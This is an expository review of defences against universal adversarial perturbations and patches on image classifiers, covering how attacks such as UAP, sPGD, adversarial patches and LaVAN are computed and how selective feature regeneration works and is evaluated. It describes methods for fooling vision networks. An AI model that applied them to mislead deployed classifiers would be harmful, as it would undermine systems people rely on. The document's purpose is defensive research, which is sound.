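# Feature regeneration layers and feature norm clipping as defences against universal adversarial perturbations

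## Universal perturbations, universal patches and what a defence must withstand

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. Since about 2013, researchers have known that small changes to the pixels, computed to mislead such a network, can make it return a wrong label, often without a person noticing any difference. The early attacks needed a new computation for every picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one pattern, computed once, can change a network's answer on most of the pictures an attacker adds it to.

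Feature regeneration and feature norm clipping both defend against this attack by altering the network itself. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) adds small trained blocks that repair the most disturbed intermediate results. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds layers that limit how large intermediate results can grow at any one place in the image. The two papers address different attacks, which matters a lot when comparing their reported performance.

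### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255. A convolutional network is a chain of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. For a network Φ with n layers, one can write this as

Φ = Φₙ ∘ … ∘ Φ₂ ∘ Φ₁

where Φ₁ acts first. The working part of a layer is the filter, a small block of weights that often spans 3 × 3 locations. The layer slides the filter across its input, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each location, and adds up the products. A simple non-linear function usually follows, for example one that sets negative results to zero. The resulting grid of values is the filter's feature map.

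A layer has dozens to thousands of filters, and each produces a feature map, which holds that filter's output at every location. The outputs of all the filters at a single location form a feature vector, whose Euclidean length is called its feature norm. Borkar and colleagues' defence, selective feature regeneration (SFR), repairs feature maps, while Yu and colleagues' feature norm clipping (FNC) layer reduces the norms of feature vectors.

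At the end of the chain the network has to turn a grid of feature vectors into one score per class. Many networks do this by global average pooling: they average the feature vectors of all locations and compare the average with a weight vector for each class. If the last grid has h × w locations with feature vectors fᵢⱼ, and class y has weight vector w(y) and offset b(y), then the score of class y for image x is

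F(y | x) = (1/hw) Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ · w(y) + b(y)

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Older networks such as CaffeNet and VGG-16, used in many of the tests, pass the whole grid through further layers of weights instead of averaging it.

### A faint pattern everywhere, or a loud one in a corner

Let k(x) be the label that the network gives to image x, and let v be a pattern of the same size as the image. For Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

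‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over natural images x. The number ξ limits the size of the pattern, δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail, and the subscript p indicates how size is measured. Most tests use the maximum norm (p = ∞), under which ξ is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value. With the usual ξ = 10, a value of 120 can end up between 110 and 130. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that a change of this size, about 4% of the full scale, is often slightly visible, which is why such patterns are commonly described as "quasi-imperceptible".

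An attacker who needs to fool the network on only one picture can use a smaller perturbation. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) report in *Universal Adversarial Training* that changes of 2 are often enough to do considerable damage on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. A universal perturbation therefore has to be larger, though not by much. With ξ = 10 and 10,000 training images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found patterns that changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

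This definition counts any change in the model's prediction, regardless of the correct label. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a class t, and the pattern must make the model classify images of all kinds as t. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) gives this condition as k(x + v) = t.

Attackers can add a faint pattern to every pixel of a digital file, and there is at least one way to do it physically. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, cite an experiment with a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which in effect adds the same pattern to every picture it takes. The more obvious physical attack is a universal patch. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to make the attack inconspicuous. They dropped the limit on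 pixel values and confined the attack to a small region. In their demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, the network classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the patched image is

x̂ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ A(p, t)

Here M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and A(p, t) is the patch p after a transformation t that sets its position, scale and rotation. The first term blanks out the image beneath the patch and the second fills the gap. The attacker then looks for the patch that solves

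maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | x̂) ]

where ŷ is the target class and the average E runs over many images and many transformations. Because of that average, the finished patch works on scenes and at positions that the attacker never tried.

A universal perturbation disturbs the feature maps slightly at every location, while a patch disturbs them heavily at a few. Yu and colleagues argue that the very long feature vectors their defence, FNC, relies on appear only when the attack is localised. Evidence that FNC stops patches is therefore not evidence that it stops universal perturbations, although Sun and colleagues list both FNC and SFR as existing defences against them.

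### How attackers find the pattern

The original algorithm, which later papers call UAP, starts from an empty pattern and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would do so. The algorithm adds that change to the pattern and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. It makes several passes through the set, stopping when the pattern fools the desired share of the images. The algorithm is slow, and Shafahi and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to finish.

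Stochastic projected gradient descent (sPGD) replaces this with ordinary optimisation. For each small batch of images, the attacker computes how changing each pixel of the pattern would affect the network's average error on the batch, moves every pixel a step in the direction that raises the error, and cuts off whatever exceeds ξ. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, has no upper limit, so a pattern that made the network extremely wrong on one image could score higher than one that fooled it on hundreds. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the error of each image. Mummadi and colleagues, who arrived at a similar cap at about the same time, set it so that the attacker gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.2. In the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, sPGD was 13 times faster than the original algorithm and brought the accuracy of several ImageNet networks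 below 20%.

Other attacks train a second network, a generator, to produce the pattern. Defenders most often test against two of these, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), or GAP, and *NAG* (2017). According to *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the GAP generator receives one fixed random input, whereas NAG draws many random inputs and adds a training objective that favours diversity, so its generator produces a range of patterns for the same target network.

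For patches, Brown and colleagues also use gradient steps, each time placing the patch on a random image at a random position, scale and angle. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) differs mainly in its objective, which raises the score of the target class while lowering the score of the class the network originally chose. Karmon and colleagues drew a new image and position at every step, from only 100 training images, and stopped once the target class had reached a probability of 0.9 thirty times in a row. Their patch measured 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area, whereas they report that the patch of Brown and colleagues needed about 10%. With pixel values inside the normal range, the network chose the target class in 74.1% of attempts on new images.

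The attacks have improved since the first defences appeared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, compare eight methods at ξ = 10 on undefended networks. The original algorithm changes 82% of labels on average, and their own method changes 96%. A defence tested mainly against the original algorithm has therefore been tested mainly against one of the weaker attacks in that comparison.

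### Why one pattern works on so many images

The literature offers two main explanations for why universal perturbations exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the network's label changes. For each of many images, they computed the smallest change that carries it across the boundary. Most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. If the directions had been unrelated, no single pattern could have done much better than random noise. A random pattern made from the 100 strongest shared directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, against 10% for an unrestricted random pattern of equal length. The optimised pattern reached 85% at that length, so shared directions explain a substantial part of the effect, and choosing the best one among them explains the rest.

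In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose that a universal perturbation is the dominant feature and the image is the noise, the reverse of the usual view. To test this, they gave VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and measured how closely the class scores correlated. For a perturbation with the target "sea lion", the scores of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the image. When they added ordinary random noise instead, the scores of the sum followed those of the image, with a correlation of 0.91 at a moderate noise level. The scores also followed those of the image when the perturbation was made for that image only, even though such perturbations also changed the label.

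The correlations in the main paper come from one randomly chosen photograph, and the dominance was weaker for untargeted patterns. A broader test by Zhang and colleagues is more persuasive. If images are only background, the attacker should not need the network's own training data, and patterns computed on unrelated photographs from the COCO dataset did change 92.2% of VGG-16's labels on ImageNet. But white images or pure random noise worked less well as background, which does not fit well with a literal reading of the claim that images are noise.

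There is a similar dispute about patches. Brown and colleagues think a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues checked which pixels would have to change to undo the misclassification, and found that much of the required change was outside the patch. In some cases, very little of it was inside. Yu and colleagues nonetheless use Brown and colleagues' explanation to derive their defence, because it lets them treat a patch's effect as nearly independent of the surrounding image.

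### Measuring success

Papers in this field report three scores, and they can disagree sharply. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern. The attack success rate applies to targeted attacks and is the share of images that receive the attacker's chosen label; Sun and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class anyway. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that still receive their correct label. (Borkar and colleagues mostly use a fourth, restoration accuracy, which mixes clean and attacked images.)

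In a hypothetical test, an attacker adds a pattern to ten photographs, none of them of a toaster, to make a network label them "toaster". Without the pattern, the undefended network labels eight correctly. With it, the network labels seven as "toaster", two correctly and one with the same wrong label as before. Defence A leaves the clean results unchanged. Under attack, it labels only one image "toaster", but five others change to various wrong labels. Defence B labels only three images correctly, with or without the pattern.

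| | Correct without the pattern | Fooling ratio | Attack success rate | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 2/10 |
| Defence A | 8/10 | 6/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 |
| Defence B | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 |

Defence A looks excellent when judged by attack success rate, but its user gets no more correct answers than before. Defence B has a perfect fooling ratio of 0/10 but is useless. Only adversarial accuracy, read alongside accuracy on clean images, shows how often the system will be right. Definitions also vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues (2020) compute the fooling ratio as the share of attacked images with a wrong label, which raises defence B's score to 7/10.

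### What the attacker knows

A test result also depends on which network the attacker used to compute the pattern. In the mildest test, the attacker computes it on a different network from the one under attack. Such patterns often transfer. Those computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on every other network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried. A harder test uses a pattern computed on the same network before the defence was added. In a white-box attack on the defence, the attacker has the complete defended network, including any inserted layers, and optimises the pattern against all of it. Borkar and colleagues, however, call an attack "white-box" when the pattern comes from the same undefended network, and call an attack on the defence itself "secondary".

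The Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) shows how much a defence's effectiveness can depend on the attacker not knowing about it. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) places this small network in front of a classifier to clean each image, adds a detector that decides when to use the cleaned version, and reports success rates of up to 97.5% on unseen perturbations. Borkar and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, later ran the original attack through PRN and the classifier together. The fooling ratio reached 0.87, compared with about 0.9 for the same classifier with no defence. Akhtar and colleagues had anticipated this risk. They recommend keeping the PRN secret and expect their detector to catch the stronger patterns that a fully informed attacker would need. Mummadi and colleagues object to add-on defences in general because they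 assume an unaware attacker. Yu and colleagues report that Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that damps suspicious image regions, fails in the same way once the attacker takes the damping into account.

Borkar and colleagues reply that real attackers may know little or nothing about the defence. That is fair for many settings, but it justifies the milder tests less than it seems to. An attacker who obtains the defended network once, by theft or because the developer published it, can compute a new universal pattern and use it on every image from then on. A test with an old pattern can show that the old pattern no longer works, but not that a new one would fail. Most disputes about these defences are therefore about the white-box attack on the defence and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

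### Cleaning the input, retraining the weights, changing the architecture

Defences such as PRN leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the pattern from the input first. The main alternative is to retrain the classifier on attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple version on a network called VGG-F, adding patterns from a pool of ten to half the training images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining, but a second round raised it to 80.0%. Shafahi and colleagues did much better by alternately updating the pattern and the weights throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, accuracy under universal attack rose from 9.2% to 91.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.5%. Mummadi and colleagues doubt whether a pattern that changes so gradually can adapt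 quickly enough to the changing weights. Retraining also adjusts every weight in the network, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

SFR and FNC instead change the network's architecture. The defender inserts new operations between the layers of Φₙ ∘ … ∘ Φ₁, where the perturbation is already visible as abnormal feature maps or feature vectors with unusually large norms. SFR freezes the original weights and trains only the inserted units, which have up to 90% fewer parameters than the network they protect. FNC has no trainable parameters. Sun and colleagues consider the altered architecture a drawback, along with SFR's need for many training perturbations, and adjust the existing weights instead. The inserted layers are also differentiable, so an attacker with a copy of the network can compute gradients through them. The secrecy that Akhtar and colleagues recommend is hardly an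 option for a defence distributed as part of the model.

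## Selective feature regeneration: finding the vulnerable filters and repairing their output

A universal perturbation disturbs some of a layer's feature maps more than others. If most of the damage comes through those maps, a defender can repair them and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Selective feature regeneration (SFR) therefore needs a way to predict, with little computation, which maps the perturbation will disturb most, and a small trained block to repair them.

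### How far a filter can amplify a perturbation

Let u be the input to a layer, r the disturbance that the attack adds to it, and W the weights of one filter. At the first layer, r is the universal perturbation itself. If φ(u) is the filter's output before any non-linear function, the disturbance in its feature map is

e = φ(u + r) − φ(u)

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so the contribution of u cancels. This leaves the output the filter would give for r alone, which is the same for every image.

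Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending against Adversarial Attacks through Resilient Feature Regeneration*, an earlier version of the SFR paper, derive a limit on e by writing the convolution as a matrix product. Take a 2 × 2 filter that slides over a 3 × 3 input with a single channel. It fits in four positions, so e has four values. If r₁ to r₉ are the nine input values, read row by row, then e = Mr with

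```
      | w11  w12   0   w21  w22   0    0    0    0  |
M  =  |  0   w11  w12   0   w21  w22   0    0    0  |
      |  0    0    0   w11  w12   0   w21  w22   0  |
      |  0    0    0    0   w11  w12   0   w21  w22 |
```

Each row stands for one position of the filter, and each contains the same four weights, padded with zeros. For any row i,

|eᵢ| = |Σⱼ mᵢⱼ rⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ |mᵢⱼ| |rⱼ| ≤ (Σⱼ |mᵢⱼ|) · maxⱼ |rⱼ|

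The sum in brackets is |w₁₁| + |w₁₂| + |w₂₁| + |w₂₂| in every row. This sum of absolute weights is the filter's l1 norm, written ‖W‖₁. The limit is therefore

‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value. For larger filters and colour images the sum simply runs over more weights. A function that sets negative values to zero cannot widen the gap between two numbers, so the limit also holds after that step. It holds for attacks measured by Euclidean length too, because a vector's largest entry never exceeds its length, but there it is usually very loose.

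Suppose the filter has the weights 2 and −1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. Its l1 norm is 5. With the usual limit of 10 per pixel, no value in its feature map can change by more than 50. Let the attacker add this pattern:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 |
| −10 | 10 | 10 |

At the top-left position, the pattern and the weights have matching signs, so the output changes by 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50, which is the limit. At the other three positions it changes by −30, 10 and −10. A filter whose four weights are all 1.25 also has an l1 norm of 5, so its limit is again 50, but the same pattern changes its output by 0, −25, 0 and 0. The largest change caused by a given pattern can thus differ by a factor of two between filters with equal norms.

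### From the limit to a ranking

All filters in a layer receive the same r, so ‖r‖∞ is a common factor and the limits differ only through ‖W‖₁. Borkar and colleagues rank each layer's filters by this norm and treat those with the largest norms as the most vulnerable. Computing the ranking takes almost no time and requires only the weights, with no images or attacks.

As the example shows, a large norm permits a large disturbance but does not guarantee one. Borkar and colleagues therefore plot the upper limit and the observed disturbance side by side for the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. They find that the ranking correlates well with the observed maximum and report similar results for other layers, though they give no correlation coefficient. There is more reason for doubt in deeper layers, where r is the disturbance left by the previous layers and can be strong in some input maps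 and weak in others. The limit applies the largest value in r to all weights, including those that act on nearly undisturbed maps.

A more serious problem is that the norm measures only the disturbance, not the filter's response to the clean image. A change of 50 matters much more in a map whose values are around 20 than in one whose values are around 500. Large weights tend to raise both the disturbance and the clean response. Researchers who prune filters to shrink networks use the same norm for this reason. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) ranks filters by ‖W‖₁ and deletes those at the bottom, on the grounds that small weights tend to produce weak feature maps. Deleting the filters with the smallest norms reduced accuracy less than deleting the same number at random or deleting those with the largest.

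So the filters that Borkar and colleagues call most vulnerable are mostly those that Li and colleagues call most important. Both descriptions can be true, and the overlap may help a defender, since repairing an important map does more good than repairing a minor one. But it weakens the claim that the norm identifies filters that are especially susceptible to attack. If we multiply one filter's weights and offset by ten, then divide by ten the weights that the next layer applies to its map, every class score stays the same, with or without an attack, in a network whose only non-linear step sets negative values to zero. The filter is no more vulnerable than before, but its norm has grown tenfold and it may now rank first. Many newer networks, including the ResNets, also rescale each feature map after the convolution, a step called batch normalisation. This largely cancels the effect of large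 weights, so in such networks the norm is a poorer guide to the disturbance that reaches the next layer.

The ranking is also less informative where the norms are nearly equal. According to *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018), the filter norms in ResNet-110 span a range of 1.7 in the first layer but only about 0.3 in the last convolutional layer. Splitting such a layer at the middle of the ranking separates filters whose norms hardly differ. This fits Borkar and colleagues' observation that disturbance varies most between filters in the early layers.

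### Removing the disturbance from half the maps

Borkar and colleagues tested whether a subset of the maps accounts for most of the damage. They took 1,000 ImageNet training images, one from each class, and added a universal perturbation made with the original algorithm. They then removed the disturbance from the top-ranked first-layer maps, left the other maps perturbed, and ran the rest of the network as usual. The table gives the accuracy when they cleaned half of the maps.

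| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked images, top-ranked half of the first-layer maps cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

In all three networks, cleaning half the maps recovered about 96% of the lost accuracy. Borkar and colleagues repeated the test on layers 2 to 5 of CaffeNet and VGG-16, cleaning one layer at a time. For most of those layers, cleaning half the maps again recovered most of the lost accuracy. In VGG-16, accuracy returned to at least 84% of its clean level.

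This result is best read as an estimate of what a perfect repair of those maps would achieve. It is not yet a defence, because removing the disturbance exactly requires knowing what each map would be for the clean image, and a deployed network has only the attacked one.

It also does not show that the ranking is responsible for the recovery. Cleaning all the first-layer maps must restore the clean accuracy completely, because everything later in the network depends on them. The test of the ranking is whether accuracy recovers faster when the highest-ranked maps are cleaned first. Borkar and colleagues report no control in which they cleaned a random half of the maps, or the lowest-ranked half. If cleaning a random half had brought CaffeNet to 0.50, the ranking would explain little of the recovery. That outcome is plausible because networks have a good deal of redundancy between filters.

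Two of the three researchers had run a control of this kind in earlier work on ordinary image distortions. Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, dealt with blur and random noise, and ranked filters by a direct measurement. For each filter they replaced its distorted map with the clean one and recorded the gain in accuracy:

τ = (accuracy with that one map cleaned) − (accuracy with no map cleaned)

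They then trained repair blocks on the filters with the highest τ and, for comparison, on those with the lowest. In every convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network very similar to CaffeNet, blocks on the top half of the filters did better than blocks on the bottom half, or even the bottom 75%. The choice of filters therefore matters, because the extra weights alone cannot explain the improvement.

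This supports the general idea behind SFR, but not the ranking by weight norm. DeepCorrect's measurement captures each filter's effect on the final label, including the strength of its clean response. Borkar and Karam used 5,000 images for each of AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional filters, so the measurement took nearly seven million predictions. Ranking by weight norm requires none.

A ranking computed from the weights alone also loses some information, because it is the same for blur, noise and every universal perturbation. In the first layer of AlexNet, the filters most susceptible to blur were mainly those that respond to edges, whereas random noise also affected many filters that respond to patches of colour. A fixed ranking may help a defender who does not know which attack will come, but the DeepCorrect results suggest that the best ranking depends on the disturbance. Borkar and colleagues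 report no comparison of weight-based and disturbance-specific rankings.

### Inside a regeneration unit

A regeneration unit has no access to the clean image, so it must estimate the undisturbed feature maps from the disturbed ones. *Robust Deep Learning Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on both methods, describes the unit's construction in the most detail. In a layer with 64 filters, such as the first layer of VGG-16, the unit works as follows.

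1. The layer computes its 64 feature maps as before. The 32 maps from the filters with the largest weight norms enter the unit, and the other 32 bypass it.
2. A 1 × 1 convolution with 32 filters combines the 32 values at each location into 32 new values. It takes in nothing from neighbouring locations.
3. Two 3 × 3 convolutions, also with 32 filters each, bring in the surroundings. After the second, every value depends on a 5 × 5 area of the maps that entered.
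4. Another 1 × 1 convolution turns the result into 32 maps of corrections. Batch normalisation and a function that sets negative values to zero follow the first three convolutions but not this last one, so a correction can be negative.
5. A skip connection adds the 32 original maps to the corrections. The repaired maps then rejoin the 32 untouched ones, and the next layer receives 64 maps as it did before.

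The skip connection makes the task easier because the unit only has to learn what to add to the maps or subtract from them, rather than rebuild their whole content, edges and textures included. For a clean image, the right correction is close to zero.

If N maps enter the unit and its inner layers have D filters each, the two 3 × 3 convolutions have 9D² weights apiece and the two 1 × 1 convolutions have ND apiece. In total that is about

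18D² + 2ND

or 20,480 weights for N = D = 32. A defender with little computing power can make the inner layers narrower. With D = 16, the unit shrinks to 5,632 weights.

Over a whole network, the units have 1.6 million weights for VGG-16, which has 131 million, and 1.4 million for GoogLeNet, which has 6.9 million. Training only the units therefore involves close to 99% fewer weights than retraining VGG-16 and about 80% fewer than retraining GoogLeNet. Weight counts are a poor guide to running time, however. As Li and colleagues point out, VGG-16 has around 90% of its weights in its final, fully connected layers, which account for less than 1% of the computation. Convolutions do more computation per weight because they apply the same few weights at every location. DeepCorrect's blocks, which are of the same type, had under 5% as many weights as AlexNet but more than tripled the computation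 per image. Borkar and Karam brought the computation back almost to its original level by narrowing the blocks and replacing the convolutions, in both the blocks and AlexNet itself, with approximations that need less computation.

In the dissertation, Borkar presents this four-layer block as one possible choice. Borkar wants a block that has enough capacity to learn the repair, adds few weights and fits into existing networks, and suggests exploring more complex blocks in later work.

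### What the units learn, and from what

Let S be the set of filters whose maps enter the unit, Φ_S(u) their maps for a clean input u, and D(·) the unit's operation. Borkar and colleagues set two conditions:

D( Φ_S(u + r) ) ≈ Φ_S(u)

D( Φ_S(u) ) ≈ Φ_S(u)

The unit repairs disturbed maps under the first condition and leaves clean maps alone under the second, so the network can use it on every image. The PRN relies on a detector because it tends to overcorrect clean images, whereas SFR has no detector.

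The sign ≈ has an unusual meaning here. It does not require the repaired map to match the clean map value by value, only that the network classifies as accurately with one as with the other. The training objective accordingly contains no clean maps at all. For K training images xₖ with correct labels yₖ, the defender minimises

J(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ L( yₖ, Φ_reg(xₖ) )

where θ stands for the weights of the unit, Φ_reg for the network with the unit inserted, and L for the error measure used to train the original network, usually cross-entropy. Every small batch contains both clean and attacked images. The attacked images push the unit towards the first condition and the clean ones towards the second.

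During training, the error signal passes backwards through the network's later layers to the unit, but only the unit's weights change. Borkar freezes the rest because retraining would force the network to relearn all its features so that they are both useful for classification and resistant to attack.

The published examples suggest that a unit does something close to actual repair of the feature maps, although its training doesn't require this. Since only the label counts, a unit could in principle produce maps that look nothing like the clean ones, as long as the frozen layers after it still give the right label. In a map from the first layer of VGG-16, the pattern of the perturbation is plainly visible before the unit and mostly gone after it. The same happened with perturbations from NAG, GAP and sPGD, although the units had been trained only on the original attack. All these examples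 come from a single filter, so they illustrate the repair but are only a limited test of it.

The defender also has to decide how many maps to repair and in how many layers. Borkar and colleagues repair half the maps in each chosen layer, because 50% was enough to recover most of the accuracy in the masking experiment. That recovery depended on clean maps, however, which a trained unit works without. They expect a higher ratio to improve accuracy further.

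Borkar and colleagues allow at most six regeneration units per network. The supporting experiment, in their supplement, tested GoogLeNet and VGG-16 with two, four, six, eight and ten units, placed after every second convolutional layer starting with the first. It measured restoration accuracy, which is accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images divided by the undefended network's accuracy on clean images. GoogLeNet reached 97% with two units and did not improve noticeably with more. VGG-16 reached 91% with two units and peaked at 96.2% with six, then declined slightly, which they attribute to overfitting.

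The target was at least 95% on most networks, and six units were enough to meet it on both networks tested. But the choice of six is based only on those two networks and one kind of attack, so it does not show how many units would be best against a white-box attack on the defence.

Training took four passes through the ImageNet training set on a single graphics processor. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, began at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after each pass.

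### Blending 25 patterns into 2,000

The units need to train on many different perturbations, because with only a handful they could learn to subtract those particular patterns and fail on any others. Borkar and colleagues consider at least 100 patterns necessary, but generating that many with the original attack algorithm is slow. They therefore compute 25 patterns for the undefended network and combine them to make 2,000 synthetic ones.

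The procedure starts with an empty pattern, v = 0. At each step it picks one of the 25 originals at random, call it v_new, and a random number α between 0 and 1, and sets

v ← α v_new + (1 − α) v

It repeats this until the Euclidean length of v exceeds a threshold η, which is the length of the shortest original.

No separate check of the pixel limit is necessary, because every step is a weighted average. If a pixel has a value between −10 and 10 in both patterns, its value in the average also lies between −10 and 10:

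|α a + (1 − α) b| ≤ α · 10 + (1 − α) · 10 = 10

The first pattern is all zeros, so the limit holds at the start and after every step. The same procedure works for attacks limited by Euclidean length, since an average of two vectors is never longer than the longer one.

Akhtar and colleagues had already faced this shortage when training the PRN, and solved it with a random walk. Their algorithm adds randomly chosen originals, each shortened to length 1 and then scaled by a random amount, until the largest pixel value reaches the limit. It then discards any result whose Euclidean length is below the originals' average. Attacks with a limit on Euclidean length need a different version of the algorithm. Borkar and colleagues replace all this with a single rule, and their patterns are also stronger. With originals that had a fooling ratio of 0.8, they measured about 0.8 for their own synthetic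 patterns and 0.67 for those of Akhtar and colleagues.

The strength comes at the expense of variety, as one can see from the stopping rule. Averaging patterns that point in unrelated directions makes the result shorter, because their values partly cancel. Take two originals at right angles to each other, a with length 1.1 and b with length 1.0, in units of the threshold. An equal blend has a length of only 0.74, so the procedure cannot stop there. With weight α on a and 1 − α on b, the squared length is

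(1.1α)² + (1 − α)² = 2.21α² − 2α + 1

This exceeds 1 only if α is greater than 2/2.21, or about 0.905. Any accepted blend of the two therefore consists almost entirely of the longer pattern, a, and its correlation with a is above 0.99. The procedure can also stop at its first step if it draws a with an α above 0.909, in which case the result is a slightly weaker copy of a.

Blending more originals does not change this much. If all the originals are at right angles to each other and none is longer than 1.1, one of them must have a weight above (1/1.1)², or about 0.83, however many are blended. If all 25 had exactly the same length, the procedure would never stop, because an average cannot be longer than the longest original in it.

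Real patterns are not exactly at right angles, but they may be close. When Borkar and colleagues selected patterns for testing, they required the correlation between any two for the same network to be at most 0.15. At that value, the threshold in the example falls only from 0.905 to about 0.89. Their measurements agree with the calculation. On average, a synthetic pattern had a correlation of at least 0.9 with its closest original, compared with 0.83 for the method of Akhtar and colleagues. They report this figure to show how well the blends preserve the attack, but it also means that the 2,000 patterns are more like 25 families of near-copies, some probably much larger than others.

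Borkar gives one example each for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The CaffeNet blend had a fooling ratio of 0.78, against 0.80 for its closest original, and the GoogLeNet blend had 0.72, against 0.75. These near-copies are still effective attacks, and their small variations may still discourage a unit from memorising exact pixel values. But Borkar and colleagues criticise earlier retraining defences for overfitting to a small set of perturbations, and the blends protect SFR from the same problem less than their number suggests. Only tests with independently computed patterns can show whether the units learned something more general.

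### Repair with and without retraining

SFR was not the first method to clean up feature maps inside a network. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that small perturbations, computed separately for each image, grow as they pass through the layers and appear in the feature maps as activity in irrelevant regions. They inserted four denoising blocks into a ResNet, spread over its depth. The best version of the block uses non-local means, a technique from image processing. It replaces the feature vector xᵢ at location i with a weighted average over all locations:

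yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

The weight f is large where xⱼ resembles xᵢ, and C normalises the result. Noise that varies between similar locations tends to cancel in the average, while the content they share remains. A 1 × 1 convolution then processes the averaged maps, and a skip connection adds the block's original input.

Removing the 1 × 1 convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and training failed without the skip connection. Xie and colleagues explain that a filter which suppresses noise also removes useful signal, so the network needs a way to recover it. Regeneration units also have both components, so this result lends some support to their design.

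Borkar and colleagues emphasise three differences from Xie and colleagues' denoising. Their units consist entirely of trainable convolutions and can learn repairs other than averaging. The method treats only half the maps in a layer, whereas Xie and colleagues denoise all of them, which risks damaging maps that were hardly disturbed. It also leaves the original network frozen. Borkar and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the benefit of treating only half the maps, such as training the same units on all of them.

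The largest difference is that selective feature regeneration keeps the network frozen, while Xie and colleagues trained every weight, using only attacked images. Before each update they ran a 30-step attack against the current network, with a limit of 16 per pixel. Training a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks this way took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. Adding the blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a 10-step attack and from 39.2% to 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack, so most of the robustness came from retraining. Retraining also reduced accuracy on clean images, to 65.3% for the network with blocks, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training.

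SFR keeps the inserted blocks and drops the retraining. The blocks look like the less effective half of the method, but they were tested against an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every image. That attacker is much harder to stop than one who must use a single pattern for all images, so a repair that adds three points in that test could add far more against a universal perturbation.

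SFR's training lacks attacks that adapt to the defence. Xie and colleagues trained on attacks that accounted for the denoising blocks by using the gradients of the complete network. The 25 patterns used to build SFR's training set were computed against a network without regeneration units. Borkar proposes to compensate afterwards by computing new patterns against the defended network and training the units further on them.

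## Tests of selective feature regeneration

Most of the published results for SFR are restoration accuracies. Akhtar and colleagues introduced this measure with the PRN, and Borkar and colleagues adopted it. If c₀ is the undefended network's accuracy on clean images, and c and a are the defended network's accuracies on clean and attacked images, the restoration accuracy on an equal mix of the two is

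R = (c + a) / 2c₀

The measure penalises a defence for any loss of accuracy on clean images, which makes sense because a user rarely knows which images an attacker has altered. But without a defence, c equals c₀, so a network that mislabels every attacked image still scores 0.5 rather than zero.

ResNet-152, a network of 152 layers, labels 79% of clean images correctly. A universal perturbation computed for it brings that down to 27%. Its score without a defence is therefore

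R = (0.79 + 0.27) / (2 × 0.79) = 0.67
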